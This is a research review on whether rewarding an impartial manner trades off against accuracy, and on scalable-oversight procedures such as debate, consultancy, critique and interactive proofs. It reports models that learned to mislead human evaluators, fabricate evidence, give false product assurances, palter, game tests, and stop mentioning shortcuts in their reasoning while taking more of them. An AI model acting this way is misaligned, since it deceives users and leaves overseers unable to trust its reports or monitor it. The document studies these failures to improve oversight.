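Suppose a model writes two answers about rent caps, each with five factual claims. One is blunt and entirely right, with a = 1 and m = 0.2. The other is measured and covers both sides but gets one figure wrong, with a = 0.8 and m = 0.9. The blunt answer scores 1 + 0.2w and the measured one 0.8 + 0.9w, so the measured one scores higher if w is more than about 0.29. If all five of its claims were false, w would have to exceed about 1.43. A fair-sounding answer with a subtle error can therefore outscore an accurate one at a much lower w than a fair-sounding answer with gross errors can.

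If raters overlook the false figure, the wrong answer can win with even less weight (w) on apparent fairness. A rater who notices the error only 30% of the time deducts 0.06 on average instead of 0.2, so the wrong answer wins at any w above 0.09.

At w = 0.5, when reviewers find every error, the right but blunt answer gets a reward of 1.10 and the wrong but fair-sounding one gets 1.25. If the model started by giving each half the time, training at β = 10 would raise the share of wrong answers to 82%. But a model can also write an answer that is both right and fair-sounding, which would get the highest reward, 1.45. The outcome therefore depends on how often the model's answers already have both qualities before training.

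The table shows four possible starting points. In each, half of the model's answers are right and half contain one false claim, while half sound fair and half sound blunt. The last two columns give the share of right answers after training at β = 10.

| Right answers before training | Reward for accuracy alone (w = 0) | Reward for manner too (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of fair-sounding, 20% of blunt | 88% | 96% |
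| 50% of fair-sounding, 50% of blunt | 88% | 88% |
| 20% of fair-sounding, 80% of blunt | 88% | 67% |
| No fair-sounding, all blunt | 88% | 18% |

Rewarding an impartial manner thus makes the model more accurate if its fair-sounding answers are already the more accurate ones, and less accurate than it could have been if they aren't. Shapira and colleagues show that when training is weak, a trait changes by about β times its covariance with the reward. For accuracy, this gives

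change in a ≈ β × [Var(a) + w × Cov(a, m)].

The variance term is the benefit of rewarding accuracy, and the covariance term is the side effect of rewarding manner. Accuracy falls only when the covariance is negative enough to outweigh the variance. In the table's third case, the two almost cancel, so weak training would barely change accuracy. Stronger training raises it because the few answers that are both right and fair-sounding eventually replace the others.

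When a developer keeps the best of several answers, even a manner unrelated to accuracy can make the chosen answer less likely to be right. If the four kinds of answer are equally common, keeping the better of two yields a right answer 75% of the time when only accuracy counts, but 62.5% of the time at w = 0.5, because tone sometimes decides the choice.

### Do raters reward an impartial manner at all?

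The weight w could be small, or negative for some parts of the manner. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong response over a hedged, accurate one because the confident response seems more complete. Training on such choices would make a model less measured. People in the PARETO study slightly preferred responses that argued their own side, but those in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study rated neutral answers higher in quality.

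Developers can also reward impartiality directly, even if raters don't favor it. Anthropic's character training rewards responses for matching a written description of a trait, so the company itself sets w. Shapira and colleagues see feedback based on explicit rules as a promising way to avoid copying raters' biases. Such feedback removes the influence of raters' taste, but errors can still go unnoticed.

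### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes errors harder for people to catch. They trained small models, now several generations old, on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. One version learned from a reward model built for this task, and another from a general one based on public votes for chatbots. In the programming task, a model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which stood in for the simple tests people tend to write.

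Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question, with access to the story, and ten minutes for each program. The false-approval rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training | All verdicts that were mistaken | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|
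| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models had barely improved at the tasks, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set.

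The evaluators put in at least as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. For the general reading reward, about half of the answers were right both before and after training, so the rates in the table imply that d′ fell from roughly 0.5 to 0.1 and the acceptance threshold fell by about 0.4. Training can evidently make evaluators worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the hypothesis predicts, by making errors harder to see without reducing the evaluators' effort.

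### A reward that couldn't see the truth

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged this result. They examined the code and found that the training software had cut each story to a fraction of its length. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story. When the researchers repeated the training, the model came to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

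They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original finding seems to be weak evidence about standard training.

The critics repeated only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators, so nobody knows whether people would have found the remaining 28% of wrong answers easier or harder to reject. In the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the problems, but Chandna and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the effect there.

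Wen's team replied to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest laboratories, and said they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because real raters don't have time to check a long article either.

The critics are right that a competent developer would want the reward model to be given the story. But the reply does describe the position of a rater who would have to look something up to find a subtle error, and usually doesn't. In the reward example, a then hardly affects r, and training can raise only the qualities that show on the surface. On this reading, the two experiments are consistent, because accuracy improved when the reward could track it and stagnated when it couldn't. Wen and colleagues also found that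 rewarding correctness itself made the models more accurate, and much less misleading when they were wrong.

### Training for satisfaction and for persuasion

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that had the relevant facts but misreported them. It examines two small Llama models trained to satisfy users of a simulated online shop. A user asks whether a product has a feature, and the model can consult a table of the product's attributes. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, one of the models claimed it was there in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When the table didn't settle the question, the rate of false assurance rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's internal probabilities suggested that it had become less inclined to report the facts, but not much more confused about them.

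Liang and colleagues also tested the trained models on political prompts, which makes their work more relevant to impartiality than the other experiments here. Vague attributions such as "many experts say" rose by about 9.8%, and paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, rose by 4.1%. An AI judge labelled the responses, and people agreed poorly on such labels, so the smaller change in particular is weak evidence. But vague attribution can easily look like balance, and training on satisfaction seems to have encouraged it even though nobody asked for neutrality.

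After training, the harm to shoppers associated with paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, nearly doubled. Vague phrases were no longer associated with worse purchases. A reviewer who looks for evasive wording would miss paltering, because each sentence is firm and true but the model has left out something important.

Persuasion and approval are different goals, but both depend on how readers react. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Targeted training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions to use a particular strategy raised it by as much as 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make it less accurate.

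The researchers' most effective training method resembles the reward example. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a reward model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The language model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the one with the highest score was sent. This made open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive but helped commercial ones much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to make much difference.

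People were persuaded mostly by information. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. When told to supply facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. A reply full of figures looks objective and gives a reviewer more to verify in the same time.

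The models in these experiments were trying to win for one side, so they had a reason to use any fact that helped it. An even-handed model lacks that incentive. It could still pad the weaker case, but the pressure to do so would be smaller and arise less often.

### Penalising the sign of a fault

Training for impartiality also discourages visible faults, such as loaded words or a missing side. A penalty on what a reviewer can see may remove the fault or only the sign of it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Taking a shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task, such as by writing a program that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem.

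*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

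In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. It was a single small run, though, and not part of any production model. The parallel with political answers is also loose. A model penalised for partisan vocabulary might stop using it and still choose studies that favour one side, but the Google case shows only that training can remove the sign of a fault without removing the fault.

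### Could training for even-handedness improve accuracy?

None of these teams trained a model to be even-handed, and there are good reasons to think that such training could make answers more accurate. Less slant means fewer errors of omission, and having to write the opposing case may also expose a mistake. A model about to report that rent caps cut new building by 15% might, on turning to the tenants' side, bring up the study that found 5%. (It might also invent a study to fill the space.)

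Even-handedness also works against sycophancy. A model that must serve opposing users equally well can't simply agree with each of them, and agreement was what the reward models in Shapira and colleagues' tests overvalued. The same researchers derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model agree with false beliefs more than it did before. For a given question, it is

λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(M₁/M₀)},

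where M₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the answers that agree with the user's mistake and M₀ is the average over those that correct it. If the reward already favours correction by this measure, the penalty is zero.

A reward for even-handedness would be a cruder version of this penalty. It would discourage one-sided agreement whether the user is right or wrong, and a model could earn it without correcting anyone. If a user said that vaccines cause autism, the model could reply that opinions differ, which neither endorses nor corrects the claim. Shapira and colleagues expect even a dedicated detector to have trouble distinguishing neutrality from mild endorsement, because people often convey a position through framing.

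There are few direct measurements. Mythos 5.1 became more even-handed without becoming more accurate, but that is a single case. The covariance in the formula above would be more informative. A developer could estimate it before training by sampling a few hundred answers, checking their facts and scoring their manner separately.

The covariance between impartial manner and accuracy probably differs by topic. On the minimum wage, where good studies disagree, an answer that presents both sides is likely to be more accurate, so rewarding it should help. On whether vaccines cause autism, the accurate answer is a blunt no. Rewarding an impartial manner equally on both kinds of question would improve some answers and make others worse, and an average over all topics could hide the loss.

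## Which review procedures depend least on how impartial a model seems?

A model's impartial manner can have less effect on a review when the verdict depends less on the reviewer's opinion of the model. A reviewer who could check every claim in an answer wouldn't need to consider how fair it sounds, but checking gets harder as models become more capable than the people and models that review them. Researchers call the problem of supervising such models scalable oversight, and they have proposed procedures in which the model itself, or a second model, helps the reviewer find mistakes.

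### One adviser or two

In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced this set-up as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, where a non-expert has to rate an expert who may be wrong. The researchers assign the consultant an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend, as a chatbot normally does. In debate, two models defend opposing answers and the judge picks one.

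An impartial manner probably matters most when there is only one adviser. The judge has no rival account to compare with the adviser's, so the judge relies heavily on whether the adviser seems trustworthy. In a debate, the judge knows that both models are trying to win, so neither can easily seem neutral. If both are copies of the same model, they are also likely to sound equally measured, in which case their tone favours neither. These points are inferences, because the experiments on these procedures didn't vary the models' manner.

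### Debate with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, and one experiment used consultancy instead of debate.

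In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19 on which people already had strong views. They recruited 68 judges, 34 with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics. The judges completed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with references to cite, and judges could question it.

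| Study | Judges | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | All | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | All | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

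In the 2026 study, the gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With so few judges, the nine-point difference in final accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points, and the debate group's 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. That group also started well below 50%, so it had more room to improve. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts verified them. Accuracy did rise after debate in the other three experiments, though none of those gains was significant on its own.

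The COVID-19 study is stronger evidence. Final accuracy across all judges was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy, a significant difference. Among sceptics alone, the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

In the same study, judges advised by a lone consultant agreed with it in the end in about 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. These rates imply that judges readily accepted the consultant's case (an acceptance threshold of about −0.7) and were only modestly successful at telling good advice from bad (a d′ of about 0.7). Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when the consultant argued against it.

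### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is a poor stand-in for a good model, which is right much more often. Critics say this makes debate look better than it is. In the COVID-19 study, if the consultant had been right 90% of the time and judges had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 79%, higher than the 70% they achieved with debate. Consultancy would have matched debate if the consultant had been right about 70% of the time.

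As with the lenient reviewer in the earlier example, the procedure with the better accuracy score would miss more errors. Judges with a lone adviser would still have accepted about 63 of every 100 wrong answers. If debate works equally well whichever side is right, judges who read debates would have accepted about 30, but they would also have rejected more right answers.

Open consultancy answers the objection by letting the model choose which side to argue. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that weak AI judges did slightly better with open consultancy than with open debate when the model had chosen correctly, and much worse when it had chosen wrongly. Suppose debate lowers accuracy by 2 points when the model is right and raises it by 20 when the model is wrong. Open consultancy would then be more accurate overall whenever the model is right more than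 91% of the time. As models improve, procedures that lead reviewers to trust them will therefore score better overall, even if reviewers catch no more of the remaining errors.

### AI judges and the critic's word

Debate helped less when Carro and colleagues tested AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but three other commercial models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The commercial models are hard to compare with people because they started with about twice the accuracy of the human debate group. Carro and colleagues suggest that these models already knew most of the facts, and that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information.

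In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate as a way to produce training labels, with a weaker model labelling a stronger model's answers as right or wrong. They used 976 programming problems, 120 logic puzzles and five pairs of models. They compared debate with open consultancy, which avoids the objection that the baseline is unfair. In the debates, a critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer, so it didn't have to attack a correct one.

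In three of the five pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that weights right and wrong answers equally. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before, so debate helped them tell right answers from wrong ones instead of just making them stricter. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, so a single critique would be a shorter substitute for a full debate.

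The other two pairs didn't benefit. Their critics were no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and their judges checked less. In one pair, the judge had verified the answer itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% with a critic present. It summarised what the critic had written instead of testing it. Such a judge still relies on how credible the speakers seem, even in a debate.

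The study tested only five pairs, and the three that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability may explain the benefit rather than these two conditions. Part of the gain in the programming task depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. The tasks also had answers that a computer could check, unlike most questions people want impartial advice on.

Debate can also fail if training teaches the critic what the judge rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with rewards from a weaker judge. When the model worked alone, it learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the reward came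 from the true answers.

That success required a limit on the critic's length. In early runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it in a similar way. A debate removes the advantage of seeming neutral, but other features of presentation, such as length, can still decide the outcome.

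### When the reviewer already trusts the model

Reviewers may favour a model's answer before any procedure starts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that this threatens scalable oversight in general, because people who expect a model to be right tend to look for evidence that it is and give that evidence more weight.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with help from GPT-3.5, whose answer was right on three of the four. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both didn't significantly change their overall accuracy, but they did better than the other half on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

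The second study gave people much more opportunity to check the answers. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw an answer by GPT-4, knowing that such answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written.

The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Accepting every answer unread would have given 75%. Participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Those who could earn $15 for each right answer showed the same pattern.

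Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and suggest that people treated support for any part of an answer as support for its conclusion. But questions that mislead a model may also mislead someone searching the web. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers were right 73% of the time, which suggests that the answers neither helped nor hurt overall. That group was too small to show whether the answers made people more confident in particular mistakes.

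The researchers also describe an "implicit consultancy" effect. A judge who knows or can guess which answer the model prefers has in effect already consulted it, even if the procedure is a debate. Someone reviewing a debate over rent caps might recall what a trusted chatbot said about them last week. If the chatbot seemed impartial then, its manner could influence the verdict, even though neither debater seems neutral.

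They propose that researchers create this bias by showing judges the model's own answer before the procedure begins, then measure whether the procedure overcomes it. Researchers should also test whether extra time helps or harms judges who start out wrong, and whether the procedure still works as questions get harder. The procedure should beat both open consultancy and simply accepting the model's answer. In 2025 they knew of no published procedure that had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. The two studies of human judges described above don't fill that gap, because both told the consultant which side to take. They did include judges with mistaken beliefs, but about the topic rather than the model's reliability.

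### Letting only the checks decide

A stricter approach is to give no weight to the model's case for its answer and accept a claim only after it has passed enough checks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts this approach from computer science, where an interactive proof lets a weak verifier question a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The reviewer can ask the model for explanations, but only the results of prescribed checks count as evidence.

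Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and c the lowest chance that the reviewer carries it out correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

q̄ = 1 − c × (1 − q).

The reviewer starts with a score of 1 and divides it by q̄ after each passed check. The reviewer rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. For δ = 5%, the score must reach 20.

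This rule limits mistakes because a false claim's score can't rise on average. If the score is M, the claim has at most a q̄ chance of passing the next check, which would raise the score to M/q̄. If the claim fails, the score drops to zero. The expected new score is therefore at most q̄ × M/q̄ = M. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, because a higher chance would push its average above 1. The limit holds however the model phrases its answers, even if it adapts them to earlier questions.

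Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large grids of numbers. The reviewer can test the result by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and comparing the outcomes. A wrong result passes at most half the time, so q = 0.5. If the reviewer does the arithmetic correctly 99% of the time, q̄ = 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. The score is 15.4 after four passes, which isn't enough, and 30.4 after five, which is. Five checks keep the chance of accepting a wrong result to about 3.3%. Under the researchers' assumptions, a right result from an honest model is accepted at least 91% of the time.

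Other tasks need far more checks. In another of their examples, a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. If a bad schedule breaks only one requirement, a randomly chosen check misses the problem 99% of the time. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, q̄ = 0.991, and the score takes 332 passed checks to reach 20. If four-fifths of the questions follow up on what the model wrote rather than being drawn at random, it takes 1,663 passed checks. Such a long review would also reject almost any good schedule, since one mistake by the reviewer can end the review. Checking all 100 requirements once would be better.

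The model's manner could still affect c, because a reviewer who trusts the model may compare the numbers carelessly. If that lowered c from 0.99 to 0.8 in the multiplication example, q̄ would rise to 0.6, and the chance of accepting a wrong result after five passes could be as high as 7.8%. The guarantee therefore depends on an accurate estimate of c, but Zhang and colleagues have not measured c in people, and their figures for human reliability are assumptions.

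Claim-by-claim checking also misses what an answer leaves out. All six statements in the earlier answer about blood pressure drugs would pass, even though the answer omits the dangerous interaction with potassium tablets. To catch the omission, a reviewer would need an independent list of what the answer should cover, like the conference organiser's list of requirements, and writing one takes expertise. Claim-by-claim checking doesn't apply to contested judgments, such as whether rent caps are fair.

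Evidence on simpler versions is discouraging. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could identify some invalid arguments, but they disagreed so much about individual steps that the combined verdict was unreliable. Recchia and colleagues tried an automated version that split GPT-4's answers into separate facts, checked each one with a web search, and had another model combine the results. This method was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly.

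By design, such a procedure ignores useful signals of reliability, including the model's record and any doubts stated in its answers. Reviewers therefore spend a lot of time checking a model that is almost always right. They could still use the record to decide which answers need a full review, as long as it comes from past checks and not from an impression of the model.

### Hiding the source and the style

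A blind review would hide the model's manner from reviewers so that it couldn't influence them. Someone would remove the model's name and perhaps also rewrite the answer without its claims of objectivity, hedges and decorative formatting. The experiments on labels suggest that hiding the name would prevent some bias, since AI judges scored the same work differently depending on its supposed author. But no study here tests a full blind review on people or counts the subtle errors it would help them catch.

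To remove individual cues from debates, researchers often give both sides the same word limit, and Carro and colleagues also showed each debate in both orders so that neither answer always came first. The word limit in the maths experiment is the clearest evidence that removing a cue can help, because the critic dominated without it. It also shows that a cue can be hard to remove without removing some of the argument.

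Rewriting an answer has a similar problem. A phrase such as "I'm not sure about this figure" may be a habit of style or an accurate warning. If a model tends to hedge when it is wrong, deleting its hedges removes one of the reviewer's best clues about where to look. The rewriting model can also introduce errors, or remove a contradiction that would have revealed an error in the original. And if an answer presents both sides of a question, a rewrite can't hide that without changing what the answer covers.

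Hiding the source can lead reviewers to check answers that aren't worth checking. Suppose half of the answers come from the careful model described earlier, which errs 2% of the time, and half from the careless one, which errs 10% of the time. Under the earlier checking rule, with the same costs, a reviewer who knows the source should check only the careless model's answers. A reviewer who doesn't know the source should check everything, because the average error rate of 6% is above the break-even rate of 3.3%. Each check of the careful model's answers then costs 2 and saves only 1.2 on average.

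As a compromise, reviewers could record a verdict on an anonymous answer, then see the model's measured error rate and have a chance to revise their verdict. Any change would show how much they relied on the source. They would still have to read every answer, so this would save less time than using the error rate to decide which answers to check.

### Planting known errors

A developer can also leave the model's manner unchanged and measure how well reviewers judge its answers, by mixing answers with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work. The share of these that reviewers reject is their correct-rejection rate. If the developer also mixes in answers known to be right, the share that reviewers accept is the other rate needed to calculate d′ and the acceptance threshold. Reviewers still see the usual names, hedges and track records, so this method discards no useful signals.

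In the closest test, which used only AI models, Zhang and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it and decided whether to accept the answer. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Haiku could ask any question, so this didn't test the scoring rule.

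Haiku may be worse at catching ordinary mistakes than those low rates suggest. When Sonnet answered the same questions honestly, its first answer was wrong on 47 of them, and Haiku accepted seven (15%) of those answers unchanged. The numbers are small, but the difference is plausible, because a deliberately wrong answer may be to an easy question, while an honest mistake is more likely on a question that the reviewer also finds hard. On a harder set of questions, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and only 25% of its right ones, which is no better than chance. Haiku was also quite strict on the science questions, accepting only 67% of the right answers.

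Planted errors should be mistakes that models have made, in the wording they used. Otherwise, reviewers may do well on the test and still miss the errors that matter. Experts must first find these mistakes, and the developer must keep the planted answers away from users and out of the training data.

The measurement also takes a lot of reviewing. To estimate a miss rate of about 40% to within 10 percentage points, a developer needs roughly 90 planted errors. If one answer in 20 contains a planted error, reviewers have to check about 1,800 answers. Planting errors more often would reduce that number, but reviewers might notice and check more carefully than they normally do.

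Telling reviewers afterwards which errors they missed might also prompt those who have stopped checking to start again. But they would learn only about their own checking, and the model's real error rate might be much lower than the test suggests.
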